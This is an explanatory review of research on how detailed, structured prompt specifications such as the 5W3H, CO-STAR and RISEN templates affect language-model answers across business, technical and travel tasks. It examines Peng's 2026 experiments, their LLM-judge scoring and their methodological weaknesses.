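# Task ambiguity and the effect of detailed prompt specifications on language-model answers

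## Specifications, constraints and ambiguous requests

A prompt, the message a user types to a large language model, can be a single sentence or a page specifying the answer's purpose, audience and length and the method the model should follow. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Peng (2026) found that the extra detail raised scores on business analysis, where short requests leave much unspecified, but lowered them on travel planning, where short requests leave little unspecified.

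A user who types "analyze the online education market" might want a five-sentence overview or, as Peng points out, a 10,000-word investment analysis. The reader might be an investor, a student or the operator of a tutoring company, and might need the analysis to decide whether to enter the market or to complete a survey for a university course. The request also doesn't specify a country or period. A model has to guess all of this, and guesses that suit the investor won't suit the student.

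"Give me a Tokyo itinerary" also requires guesses about dates, budget and travelling companions. But Peng argues that nearly everyone who types it wants something like three to five days of popular attractions, with some practical tips. Such a plan will suit most travellers well enough, and someone with only two days can cross out the extra days.

Both are *simple prompts*, meaning one-sentence requests without a specification. A *specification* is the part of a prompt where the user describes what the answer must be like, beyond naming the task. It consists of *constraints*, which are individually checkable demands, such as a length of 2,000 words or a table of market shares. A *requirement* is something the user needs from the answer, whether or not it appears in the prompt. A user who needs this year's figures but forgets to ask for them has a requirement without a constraint. A constraint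 can also match no requirement, as when a user copies a template that specifies ten data points but would have been happy with six.

A model's *default* is how it handles a requirement that the user leaves out. Sometimes the default is what the user wanted. A constraint is *redundant* if the answer would have met it anyway. For example, "include popular attractions" is presumably redundant in a request for a Tokyo itinerary.

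*Underspecification* occurs when a prompt omits requirements that matter to the user. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer's prompt for a travel-advice chatbot. The prompt describes the chatbot's role, asks for a friendly tone, forbids it from handling bookings and instructs it to clarify vague preferences, but doesn't mention weather warnings or visas. Whether the chatbot tells a traveller about either then depends on the default behaviour of the model the developer uses.

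A model can also address a gap in the request directly. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. It sorts runs by whether the agent answers with no sign of recognising the gap, states an assumption and carries on, or stops to ask the user. Agents that recognised a gap usually stated an assumption and rarely asked.

### Ambiguity, missing facts and open questions

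*Ambiguity* is the degree to which a request allows several readings that call for different answers. It is easy to confuse with underspecification. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) offers probably the cleanest way to separate them, by dividing problem solving into working out what the question is and then computing the answer. Ambiguity arises in the first step, when the words fit more than one question and each of those questions has an answer. Underspecification arises in the second, when the question is clear but a necessary fact is missing. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If x₀ is the number she started with and y the number left, then y = x₀ − 1. The question is clear, but it can't be answered without x₀.

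Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that ambiguity tends to be visible because the competing readings are present in the request. A missing fact leaves no trace, so a model can fill in a value without saying so and answer confidently. This seems right for a word like "Georgia", which is a country and an American state. It is less convincing for the market request, where no particular word is ambiguous and the competing readings come from who might be asking. Omitting the audience and purpose creates that ambiguity, because several quite different documents then fit the request. Other omissions, as in the example of Janet's eggs, leave only one reading.

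Researchers use these terms in different ways. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) classifies questions with ambiguous words or references as one type of underspecified question. Yang and colleagues define underspecification partly by the condition that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible", which is close to ambiguity as defined here. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) cites the linguist Massimo Poesio's view that ambiguity is among the hardest features of language to define. Two papers that report how many prompts are "ambiguous" may therefore be counting different things.

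Both concepts are distinct from difficulty. Janet's problem, for example, takes only one subtraction. Li and colleagues measure difficulty separately, using measures such as the number of variables and the depth of search a solution needs. They found that being good at solving problems did not guarantee being good at spotting missing information. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right clarifying question in fewer than half of the logic and planning problems, and had trouble even with problems they could solve when nothing was missing.

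Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, distinguish ambiguous questions from open-ended ones by calling a question ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be right on a single reading of the question. "How should I organize my desk?" also produces varied answers, but it is open-ended because many tips can all be good advice at once.

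That test works better for factual questions than for documents. An overview for students and a memo for investors need not contradict each other, so applying the test literally would put the market request in the same category as the desk example. A better test for documents is whether an answer that serves one plausible user would fail another. By that standard, the market request is highly ambiguous, while the Tokyo request is mostly just open-ended, since many different itineraries would satisfy the same traveller.

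### A hard case: the traveller's visa

Suppose a traveller writes "plan three weeks in Tokyo for me" without saying which passport they hold. According to the Japan National Tourism Organization's *Entry Into Japan and Visa Information*, passport holders of some countries need no visa for tourist stays of up to 90 days. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Exemption of Visa (Short-Term Stay)* (2025) lists 73 countries and regions, some with much shorter exemptions (30 days for Brunei and 15 for Thailand). A three-week trip is within the exemption for a visitor from Brunei but too long for one from Thailand, and a visitor from a country not on the list would need to arrange a visa first.

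The request is not ambiguous, because everyone understands what the traveller wants. Whether it is underspecified is less clear under the strict definition that Li and colleagues use. A model can write a good three-week plan without knowing which passport the traveller holds, and only the separate question "do I need a visa?" can't be answered without it. The definition from Yang and colleagues fits the case better because it concerns requirements, and the traveller needs a reminder about entry rules but did not ask for one. Yang and colleagues call this kind of requirement conditional, since it applies to international trips but not domestic ones. A model can meet it without knowing the passport by telling the traveller to check the exemption list.

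So a request can be low in ambiguity and still omit something important. Peng calls travel planning a low-ambiguity task, meaning that people largely agree on what an itinerary is. A longer prompt does not necessarily include what is missing, since someone could write 400 words about temples and noodle shops without mentioning their passport.

### Stating the task and checking the answer

A user can also state a task clearly and still be unable to check the answer. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish a *statement specification*, which describes what the task should accomplish, from a *solution specification*, which describes how to verify the result. In one example, a user requests a Java program that counts how often the word "The" occurs in a file. The request is slightly ambiguous because it does not say whether lowercase "the" counts. The generated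 program ignored case, and adding "Make the comparison case-sensitive" fixed this. The user still cannot check the program's counts, so Stoica and colleagues suggest supplying test files in which the number of occurrences is known.

Some constraints both describe the answer and give the reader a way to check it. If a prompt asks for 2,000 words, the reader can count them. A request for an answer "useful to an investor" includes no such test, though it surely matters more to an investor than the length does.

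### Templates for specifications

Peng's experiments use the 5W3H template, which extends the journalist's list of questions to eight dimensions: What, Why, Who, When, Where, How-to-do, How-much and How-feel. Only What is compulsory, according to Peng's later paper, *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026). The table below expands the market request in the style of a specification Peng published for a report on China's electric-vehicle market.

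| Dimension | What it covers | "Analyze the online education market" |
|---|---|---|
| What | The task or deliverable | An analytical report on the online education market |
| Why | Purpose and criteria for success | To decide whether to enter the market |
| Who | Audience and author's role | For investors, in the role of an industry analyst |
| When | Period, freshness, deadlines | Data from the past two years |
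| Where | Geographic scope and setting | China only, for internal use |
| How-to-do | Methods and procedure | Market-share comparison and a review of competitors |
| How-much | Length, counts, coverage | 2,000 words, five sections, at least ten data points |
| How-feel | Tone and style | Professional, with figures behind each claim |

Peng's system stores these fields in JSON, a machine-readable data format, and then rewrites them as ordinary prose, called a *rendered specification*. For the table above, it might begin: "As an industry analyst, write a 2,000-word report on China's online education market for investors who are deciding whether to enter it."

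The user in this example supplied only the first row. Every other row is a guess, and most of the guesses are wrong if the user is a student. This matters because few people will fill in eight fields by hand. Peng, whose affiliations include the company Huizhou Lateni AI Technology, used a tool on the platform lateni.com in which a language model fills in the other seven fields from the user's sentence, producing an *AI-expanded specification*. The tool's instructions tell the model to act as a business analyst and project manager, and Peng acknowledges that this may tilt its specifications towards business-style tasks. The user can see and correct wrong guesses in the draft before the model answers.

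Two other templates in the same research are CO-STAR and RISEN. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, teaches its officers CO-STAR, which stands for Context, Objective, Style, Tone, Audience and Response. The sample prompt in GovTech's *Mastering the art of prompt engineering with Empower* (2025) is for a charity worker's mailing on climate change. It specifies an informal, friendly mailing of about 350 words for readers in Singapore. RISEN comes from a newsletter, Prompt Entrepreneur's *Prompt Playbook*, which expands it as Role, Instructions, Steps, End goal and Narrowing, and warns that very long prompts can bury the key instructions. The wording varies between sources. *Prompt Engineering*, a guide from the Orbis Cascade Alliance, a library consortium, has Role, Input, Steps, Expectation and Narrowing.

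Peng argues that 5W3H covers more than CO-STAR or RISEN, because CO-STAR has no place for purpose, time, location or quantity and RISEN has none for purpose, time, location or tone. The comparison is not entirely fair. GovTech puts the 350-word limit under CO-STAR's Response field, and the Context field could hold a purpose, a date or a place. Prompt Entrepreneur explains RISEN's End goal as the ultimate purpose of the prompt. The templates differ mainly in which details they bring to the user's attention, and a determined user could fit nearly the same constraints into any of them.

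### How the experiments score answers

Most experiments on these templates use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores language models' answers. The judge in Peng's experiments is DeepSeek-V3, and the score that matters most is *goal alignment*, a whole number from 1 to 5 for how well an answer serves what the user wanted. A 5 means that the user could use the answer immediately. A 3 means that the answer completes the task but serves the wrong purpose, such as a literary essay for someone who needed a framework for a decision. A 1 means that the answer is irrelevant. A simple prompt doesn't state the user's purpose, so the judge assumes the most likely one, and the score depends partly on that guess.

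*Cohen's d* expresses the gap between two sets of scores relative to their spread. It is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average:

d = (average with specification − average with simple prompt) / standard deviation

Across all 60 tasks in Peng's first experiment, answers to rendered specifications averaged 4.606 and answers to simple prompts averaged 4.344, a difference of 0.262. The standard deviations were 0.543 and 0.825, which combine to about 0.70, so the effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.262 / 0.70, or roughly 0.37. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A negative d means that the simple prompt scored higher.

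That is a modest effect. The Mann-Whitney U that Peng reports implies that a randomly chosen answer to the specification would score higher than a randomly chosen answer from the other group about 57% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Ties are common because the median score in both groups was already 5.

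## The first experiment: gains in business analysis, a loss in travel planning

Peng's first experiment, from March 2026, used 20 business tasks, 20 technical tasks and 20 travel tasks, all in Chinese. The specification raised scores by an average of 0.262 points across all three kinds of task, but lowered them on the travel tasks.

### The tasks, prompts and models

According to *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026), a follow-up paper that reuses the same Chinese scores, the travel tasks were guides to cities in Asia and Europe and the business tasks were mainly market analyses. The business tasks also included less typical items, such as designing a psychological training experiment for firefighters. The technical tasks involved writing explanations and research plans, such as explaining to software engineers how DNA works.

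Each task came in three versions. For one business task, the simple prompt was "Analyze the competitive landscape of China's new energy vehicle market". The rendered specification told the model to act as a senior automotive analyst writing for executives making strategic decisions. It restricted the report to China and to 2024 data, and ruled out investment advice. It required market shares for the top five brands, projections for the next three to five years, and an analysis using Porter's Five Forces, a standard framework for assessing competition in an industry. The report had to be about 2,000 words long and include tables. The third version, *raw JSON*, gave the specification as a list of labelled fields, before it was rewritten as prose.

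Peng gave each version of the prompt once to DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi, all old models by December 2026. That produced 540 answers, 180 per version. DeepSeek-V3 then scored every answer, including its own, using both the prompt and the answer. It had to infer the purpose behind a simple prompt, but a specification gave it explicit demands to check the answer against.

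### Scores by domain

| Tasks | Simple prompt | Raw JSON | Rendered specification | Rendered minus simple | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.817 | 4.150 | 4.500 | +0.683 | 0.895 | < 0.001 |
| Technical | 4.417 | 4.183 | 4.783 | +0.366 | 0.600 | 0.003 |
| Travel | 4.800 | 3.950 | 4.533 | −0.267 | −0.547 | 0.002 |
| All | 4.344 | 4.094 | 4.606 | +0.262 | 0.374 | 0.006 |

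The last two columns compare rendered specifications with simple prompts. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two kinds of prompt were equally good.

Goal alignment is scored in whole numbers and each domain average covers 60 answers, so the averages convert exactly into total points. Compared with simple prompts, the rendered specification raised the total by 41 points in business and 22 on technical tasks, but lowered it by 16 in travel. Answers to simple travel prompts already scored 288 of 300 possible points, so even a perfect specification could have added only 12, compared with 71 in business and 35 on technical tasks.

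Relative to that room for improvement, the specification helped slightly more on technical tasks, where it recovered 63% of the missing points, than on business tasks, where it recovered 58%. The business gain was large mostly because the simple prompts scored so low. The rendered specifications scored almost the same in business and travel, 4.500 and 4.533, while the simple prompts scored nearly a full point apart. Ambiguity may still matter, since it could be why the simple business prompts scored low.

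The effect size for travel also makes the loss look bigger than it was, because Cohen's d divides the change by the spread of the scores, and travel scores were close together. The loss of 16 points is about two-fifths the size of the business gain, but its d of −0.547 is about three-fifths the size of the business d.

### An essay for a compliance officer

One business task concerned strategic decisions about penalties. Given the simple prompt, the model wrote a literary essay on the philosophical tension between legal and moral frameworks. Peng thinks the user wanted a decision framework that practitioners could apply immediately. The specification called for a structured guide for compliance officers, with precedents, and the model responded with a matrix of three severity levels and representative cases.

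The judge gave the essay 2 for goal alignment and the matrix 5. It scored overall quality separately, giving the essay 4 and the matrix 5. So it rated the essay as well made but of little use to the person asking. An ambiguous request can lead to such an answer, since a sentence about penalties is unlikely to rule out an essay.

The verdict depends on who that person was, though. The judge was given only the simple prompt with the essay, and had to assume that a practitioner had written the prompt. A philosophy student might have preferred the essay. The 2 is also a little harsh by Peng's own scale, which gives a literary essay in place of a decision framework as its example of a 3. Peng picked this case as an illustration, and its three-point gap is more than four times the average gain in business.

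### Why raw JSON did worse overall but better in business

Across all 60 tasks, prompts with raw JSON specifications averaged 4.094, a quarter of a point below simple prompts with no specification and half a point below rendered specifications. Qwen-Max had the largest drop, from 4.150 with simple prompts to 3.667 with JSON. Kimi fell from 3.950 to 3.700, and DeepSeek-V3's score barely changed.

Peng offers several reasons. Models without training on this format have to infer what the fields mean, and may ignore or misread some. A JSON prompt can also lead a model to answer in JSON, and several answers did come back that way regardless of the format the user needed. Finally, Peng had simplified the content by hand to fit the format.

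The published example supports this last point, because the JSON version of the car-market prompt lacks the limit to 2024 data, the tables and the horizon of three to five years. Yet in the follow-up paper, Peng describes the JSON and rendered versions as the same specification in two forms. If the JSON prompts contained less, part of the half-point gap comes from the missing content, and the format itself did less harm than the averages suggest.

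In business analysis, raw JSON averaged 4.150 and the simple prompt 3.817, a total difference of 20 points over 60 answers. Peng's explanation is that a bare request for a market analysis leaves the reader and purpose open, while the JSON specifies both, even if the model misreads other fields. In travel planning, where the model could infer the reader and purpose well enough from the simple prompt, the JSON lowered the total score by 51 points.

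This seems to me a stronger hint that ambiguity matters than the result for rendered specifications.

The specification scored higher even though its clumsy format worked against it. But the advantage nearly disappeared on other models. In a later experiment, Peng found that raw JSON led in business by only 4.278 to 4.239.

### Why travel scores fell

Peng's explanation for the travel result has four steps:

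1. Most travellers want much the same kind of itinerary, so the model's default already suits them and the specification has little to clarify.
2. The specification still adds demands of its own, many of them minor.
3. The model misses some of these.
4. The judge, checking the answer against the specification, marks it down for the misses. An answer to a simple prompt faces no such list.

A sample travel specification in Peng's follow-up paper shows how a detailed prompt could lower an answer's score without making the answer less useful. It is for a five-day guide to Tokyo, aimed at urban professionals aged 25 to 35 who are visiting Japan for the first time. The guide must cover at least five attractions, exclude closed venues, include a cost table and run to between 1,200 and 1,500 words. Suppose a model writes an excellent guide of 1,700 words, with prices in the text but no table. The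 same guide could earn a 5 as a reply to a simple prompt but might earn a 4 as a reply to the specification, because it misses two constraints.

Some specifications make it much easier for an answer to fall short. *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026) reproduces one from a later experiment, for a guide to New York, that requires 15 to 20 major attractions, 10 to 15 restaurants and five to eight neighbourhoods. A guide with nine good restaurants would not meet this specification, though few visitors could eat at more than nine in five days.

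Peng states this explanation as fact, but it is an interpretation of the averages. Peng doesn't report how many constraints the travel answers missed. The closest measure is a constraint-adherence score, which averaged 4.467 out of 5 for rendered specifications across all three domains (simple prompts got a perfect 5 because they had no constraints to break). The judge therefore found some misses, but this average can't show whether travel answers had more of them, or whether the answers with misses were the ones that lost points for goal alignment.

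The released data don't appear to settle it either. *Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) lists goal alignment and prompt type as the main variables for the first experiment's 540 answers, with no tally of missed constraints. The repository does include prompts and answers, so someone could count the misses by hand. The judge also had to give a sentence or two of reasoning with each score, and that reasoning would show whether it penalised missing tables and wrong word counts.

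Peng later broke down by domain the composite score, an average of five quality ratings that include constraint adherence. Moving from simple prompts to rendered specifications lowered the score from 4.857 to 4.563 in travel, and by more in business, from 4.777 to 4.370. Missed constraints are therefore unlikely to be unique to travel. Peng's account can still hold if business answers also lost marks for missed constraints but gained more from a clear audience and purpose, while travel answers had no such gain to offset their losses.

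DeepSeek-V3's answers to rendered specifications averaged exactly 5.000, so all 60 of them, including the 20 on travel, got the top score. The entire travel loss must therefore come from Qwen-Max and Kimi, whose scores fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points on average. Perhaps DeepSeek-V3 follows instructions more closely and missed fewer constraints. But it was also the judge, and Peng concludes that it favoured its own answers. If so, it may have overlooked misses that it penalised in the other two models. Leaving out DeepSeek-V3's answers raises the overall gain from 0.262 to 0.358 and d from 0.374 to 0.501, so favouritism doesn't explain the benefit of specifications, but it does make it hard to know how common the travel problem was.

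Having a different judge score the travel answers could help explain the loss, especially if that judge didn't see the specifications. If Peng is right, most of the loss should disappear. If it remains, the specifications probably made the guides worse, perhaps by leaving less room for practical advice.

### Weaknesses in the design

Peng never measured how ambiguous the 60 tasks were. Peng labelled business tasks as high in ambiguity, technical tasks as medium and travel tasks as low, which is also the order of the gains. These labels came after the results, so the experiment can suggest a theory but can't also test it. The labels are also inconsistent with the follow-up paper, where Peng refers to "open-ended, ambiguous tasks" when commenting on Japanese travel scores. A later measurement does support the original low label for travel, as models compensated for an omitted part of the specification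 in 51% of travel cases and only 23% of business cases.

The simple prompts may also have differed in how much detail they contained. Peng's one-sentence travel example already specifies a five-day Tokyo guide with major attractions, budget information and transport tips, while the car-market prompt names a country and a topic but leaves the form of the report open. Travel planning may seem clear partly because of how the prompts were worded, and a barer request such as "give me a Tokyo itinerary" might have scored lower.

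Peng acknowledges another weakness, that the experiment had no record of what each user wanted apart from the prompts. In the firefighter task, for example, the specification described a team of 25 at an emergency command centre, three 60-minute sessions a week and a budget of 80,000 yuan. The simple prompt produced a generic template, which scored 3, and the specification produced a plan with a budget breakdown, which scored 5. No model could have guessed the size of the team or the budget. The comparison therefore shows that a model can use facts when it has them, but it is little evidence about ambiguity. It would be fairer to write down each user's needs first, then build both prompts from that description and judge both answers against it.

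Peng also did not correct for running several significance tests, which raises the chance that at least one finding is a fluke. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With three domains that gives about 0.017, and all three results still pass. More seriously, the tests treat the 60 answers in each domain as independent, when they come from 20 tasks that each went to three models. One badly written travel specification could have lowered the scores of all three. The overall p-value is also uncertain, because Peng first reported 0.006 and then, in a follow-up, 0.013 for the same comparison. The second figure is about double the first, so the original test was probably one-sided, able to detect only a gain.

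Peng's accounts also differ on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The original paper gives it as 0 for every prompt, but the two later papers give it as 0.7 for the simple prompts and 0 for the others. If the later papers are right, randomness could account for part of any difference between simple prompts and specifications. It wouldn't easily explain why the difference was positive in business and negative in travel, because the settings were the same in both.

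Finally, Peng created the 5W3H template and co-founded the company that develops tools for writing such prompts, an interest that Peng declares. All the data come from Peng's own research programme, and no outside team has replicated them yet. The original paper reports the travel loss and recommends using specifications selectively. Peng summarises the same 540 answers less carefully in the later *Intent Signal Theory*, describing them as showing "consistently higher alignment scores than unstructured prompts" without mentioning travel.

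## Repeats in other languages and on other models

Peng followed the Chinese experiment with two larger ones. One repeated the 60 tasks in English and Japanese on the same Chinese-made models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Kimi. The other used three American models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added the CO-STAR and RISEN templates. Neither reproduced the combination of a large business gain and a travel loss. In English, the travel loss recurred without the business gain, and on the American models there were average gains for all three kinds of task.

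### English and Japanese versions of the tasks

The translated experiment has 2,160 answers, 720 in each language. A quarter of the 2,160 are the Chinese answers from the first experiment, so the Chinese scores for simple prompts and rendered specifications do not come from a new run.

The Chinese repeat adds specifications expanded by AI. DeepSeek-V3 expanded each simple prompt into about 1,000 words under labelled headings, and nobody corrected the result. DeepSeek-V3 then answered the prompts alongside the other two models and judged all the answers.

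| Language | Tasks | Simple prompt | Rendered specification | AI-expanded specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Business | 3.817 | 4.500 | 3.967 |
| Chinese | Technical | 4.417 | 4.783 | 4.633 |
| Chinese | Travel | 4.800 | 4.533 | 4.883 |
| Chinese | All | 4.344 | 4.606 | 4.494 |
| English | Business | 3.883 | 3.733 | 4.050 |
| English | Technical | 4.600 | 4.583 | 4.117 |
| English | Travel | 4.983 | 4.367 | 4.533 |
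| English | All | 4.489 | 4.228 | 4.233 |
| Japanese | Business | 4.417 | 4.383 | 4.100 |
| Japanese | Technical | 4.817 | 4.283 | 4.300 |
| Japanese | Travel | 4.683 | 4.650 | 4.767 |
| Japanese | All | 4.639 | 4.439 | 4.389 |

Across all English tasks, the simple prompt scored 0.261 points higher than the rendered specification (p < 0.001, d = −0.351), whereas in Chinese it had scored lower by the same margin. In Japanese, it scored 0.200 points higher (p = 0.027, d = −0.281). The simple prompt also scored about a quarter of a point higher than the AI-expanded specification in both English and Japanese.

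Most of the English loss came from travel, where the rendered specification lowered the total by 37 points out of a possible 300. Business lost 9 points and technical tasks lost 1. In Japanese, technical tasks lost 32 points, while business and travel lost 2 each.

The simple prompt's score predicts the losses better than the kind of task does. The rendered specification lowered scores most in the three groups where the simple prompt averaged 4.8 or more: English travel, Japanese technical tasks and Chinese travel. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since scores near 5 have little room to rise. Of the 60 answers to simple English travel prompts, 59 scored 5 and one scored 4. But the pattern also suggests that the travel loss depends less on the subject than on how highly the judge already rated the plain answers. Neither explanation fits English business well, because the simple prompt left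 plenty of room for improvement there and the specification still lowered the score.

Peng suggests that English-language models treat headings such as "Task Goal (What)" as a form to fill in, but the same three models did well with Chinese headings. The English travel scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. Answers to the simple prompts averaged 4.983 for goal alignment but only 3.293 on five ratings of quality, so the judge apparently found them ideal for the user but mediocre in quality.

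Temperature is another complication, because the simple prompts ran at 0.7 and the specifications at 0. Peng's papers give conflicting accounts of whether the first experiment also used these settings. If it didn't, the Chinese simple prompts ran at 0 and the English and Japanese ones at 0.7, so the three languages aren't strictly comparable.

### Specifications written by a model

Peng reports as the central finding that AI-expanded specifications matched hand-written ones, with no significant difference in goal alignment in any language. If so, users could type one sentence and get the benefit of an eight-field specification.

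The averages match partly because larger differences cancel out. In Chinese, the AI-expanded version scored 32 points lower than the hand-written one in business and 21 points higher in travel. In English and Japanese, both versions did worse than the sentence alone.

The Chinese travel result also counts against Peng's explanation of the original loss, that specifications add minor demands that models then miss. A 1,000-word expansion presumably contains more of these demands than the hand-written version, so it should have made the loss worse. But the AI-expanded version scored higher than the simple prompt, averaging 4.883 against 4.800.

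DeepSeek-V3's specifications may have required things that models put in an itinerary anyway. Or, as the judge, DeepSeek-V3 may have scored too leniently the answers that followed a specification it had written, a possible bias that Peng acknowledges. The result did not carry over to English, where travel still lost 27 points with AI expansion.

In Chinese business tasks, AI expansion raised scores by only 9 points over the simple prompt, compared with 41 for the hand-written specification. Wrong guesses about the reader and purpose should not explain the smaller gain, because the judge checked each answer against the expanded specification, which included those guesses.

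### The shifting label of travel tasks

In the original paper, Peng explains the loss by saying that travel planning is inherently low in ambiguity. In the translated experiment, Peng describes travel tasks as "more open-ended with broad audiences" and business tasks as having "more defined professional audiences".

The two descriptions of travel can both be true, because a request can be open-ended without being ambiguous. The new description of business tasks is harder to reconcile with the original paper, which attributes the business gain to bare requests leaving the audience unclear.

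Peng's classification of travel tasks then changes again. AI expansion raised Japanese travel scores slightly, which Peng takes as a sign that such prompts may suit ambiguous tasks. In the experiment on American models, however, he calls travel tasks simple to explain why GPT-4o could handle a long specification for them. He therefore treats travel as ambiguous where specifications help and unambiguous where they hurt. To his credit, Peng says in the translated experiment that he would rather not classify tasks in advance, but a theory that ambiguity predicts the benefit requires doing so.

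### Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini

The experiment on American models used the same 60 tasks in all three languages, with six kinds of prompt, and produced 3,240 answers. Peng set the temperature to 0 throughout. Qwen-Max wrote the AI-expanded specifications and DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, so no model judged its own output. Peng also changed what the judge was shown, which makes comparisons with the earlier scores unreliable.

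| Tasks | Simple prompt | Rendered specification | AI-expanded specification | CO-STAR | RISEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.239 | 4.750 | 4.906 | 4.994 | 4.983 |
| Technical | 4.539 | 4.633 | 4.911 | 4.978 | 4.989 |
| Travel | 4.611 | 4.667 | 4.972 | 4.961 | 4.978 |
| All | 4.463 | 4.683 | 4.930 | 4.978 | 4.983 |

AI expansion raised scores by 0.667 points on business tasks, 0.372 on technical tasks and 0.361 on travel tasks. Business gained most mainly because the simple prompt scored lower there. AI expansion recovered 93% of the points that the simple prompt had missed in travel, 88% in business and 81% on technical tasks.

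The hand-written rendered specification gives the ambiguity theory better support. It recovered 67% of the missing points on business tasks, 20% on technical tasks and 14% on travel tasks. The original labels predict this order, and differences in room for improvement don't explain it. It also appeared on models Peng had not used before.

English scores also fell on all three American models, which those averages don't show. English answers to the rendered specification averaged 4.250, compared with 4.500 for the simple prompt, almost the same drop as on the Chinese models.

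The text of the English specifications, which Peng translated field by field, seems a more likely cause of the low scores than English itself, because AI-expanded, CO-STAR and RISEN prompts in English all averaged above 4.95. The raw JSON prompts use the same kind of fields, and their averages fit this explanation, at 3.111 in English and about 4.65 in Chinese and Japanese. The translation may have kept an instruction to write in Chinese, which ends the sample specification Peng published with the first experiment and would have led to low scores in English. The prompts are public, so someone could check.

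If the English specifications were faulty, the lack of a business gain in English is weak evidence against the theory. But those faults wouldn't explain why DeepSeek-V3's own English expansions did worse than simple prompts on the Chinese models.

Peng emphasises a different result, that structured prompts made scores up to 24 times less variable across languages. The standard deviation fell from 0.470 with simple prompts to about 0.02 with CO-STAR and RISEN. But 0.470 is the spread of nine averages, one for each model in each language, so it includes differences between models. The fall is also to be expected when nearly every answer scores 5. The hand-written 5W3H specification instead increased the spread between languages on every model, because its English scores were low.

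### 5W3H against CO-STAR and RISEN

The scores give little reason to prefer any of the three templates. Out of 2,700 possible points, answers to AI-expanded 5W3H prompts lost 38, answers to CO-STAR prompts lost 12 and answers to RISEN prompts lost 9, compared with about 290 for simple prompts. GPT-4o's answers in Japanese account for 24 of the 38 points lost with 5W3H.

Peng ran a formal equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is reliably smaller than a chosen margin, here 0.2 points. All three pairs of templates passed. He concludes that the benefit comes from breaking a request into explicit parts, whichever template is used, but acknowledges that templates scoring above 4.9 out of 5 could differ in ways the scale can't detect.

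The comparison was also uneven because a model wrote the 5W3H prompts, while Peng wrote the CO-STAR and RISEN ones by hand, and the 5W3H prompts tended to be longer. The large advantage over simple prompts may therefore come as much from the added content as from how the templates organise it.

Peng later summarised both follow-ups more favourably than their scores justify. He wrote that 5W3H outperformed CO-STAR and RISEN on "fidelity-sensitive dimensions", but the experiment measured only goal alignment, on which 5W3H came last of the three. He also wrote that the advantage of structured prompts "survives translation", but on the Chinese models the simple prompt won in both new languages.

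### Encoding overhead

Among the American models, AI expansion clearly lowered the average score only for GPT-4o in Japanese, from 4.950 to 4.600. The travel score stayed at a perfect 5.000, but the business score fell to 4.450 and the technical score to 4.350. Claude scored 4.950 or higher on all three types of task with the same prompts. The judge's comments on GPT-4o's answers mentioned missing figures, visual elements and sections that the specification had requested.

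Peng calls this *encoding overhead*, meaning that a specification can contain more than a model is able to carry out. He expresses the idea as a rough relationship:

change in goal alignment ≈ gain from structure − overhead

The overhead grows with the number of dimensions in the specification and the complexity of the task, and shrinks as the model becomes more capable. Peng says this isn't a formal equation, and he doesn't measure any of its terms.

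The number of dimensions probably did not cause the problem, because the hand-written 5W3H specification covers the same eight dimensions and GPT-4o's Japanese answers to it averaged 4.917, almost as high as with the simple prompt. Something else about the AI-written version must have mattered, perhaps its length or its specific requirements.

The case is also less isolated than Peng's term "anomaly" suggests. On the Chinese models, AI expansion in Japanese lowered the business total by 19 points and the technical total by 31, and raised the travel total by 5. A different model wrote those expansions, and different models answered them.

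This is the reverse of the first experiment, in which only travel tasks did worse. Peng's relationship can fit both results if the gain from structure is assumed to be small in one case and the overhead large in the other. Without a way to estimate either term beforehand, a user can't use the relationship to predict which result to expect.

Outside evidence supports the basic idea that a prompt can contain too much detail. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) tested 20 older open models on restoring missing sentences in stories and articles. The instructions ranged from none to a detailed list of sub-tasks with worked examples. GPT-4.1-mini scored the quality of the results from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.70 with no instructions to 3.80 with a paragraph of guidance, stayed about level with a bulleted list, and fell to 3.64 when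 the prompt also included examples.

Eighteen of the 20 models got worse at that last step. One with 1.5 billion parameters fell almost a point, from 3.316 to 2.328, while the two that improved had 24 and 27 billion. This fits the idea that less capable models have more trouble with heavy prompts, although a Llama model with 70 billion parameters also lost 0.28. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the examples drew attention away from the story, which is a different problem from having too many demands to meet.

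*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger drop for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a single puzzle called the "car wash problem". The model solved it in all 100 attempts with a ten-line prompt that laid out how to reason. When the same structure was part of a longer prompt, the model succeeded in 0% or 30% of attempts, depending on what else the prompt contained.

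### Do weaker models gain more?

AI expansion raised Gemini's average by 1.006 points, Claude's by 0.217 and GPT-4o's by 0.178. Peng calls this *weak-model compensation*. On this view, a weaker model needs the prompt to state details that a stronger model can infer.

"Weak" here means only that Gemini scored low on the simple prompts. The word doesn't suit Gemini 2.5 Pro in general. For example, it had the highest score, slightly ahead of GPT-5, when *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on questions about images.

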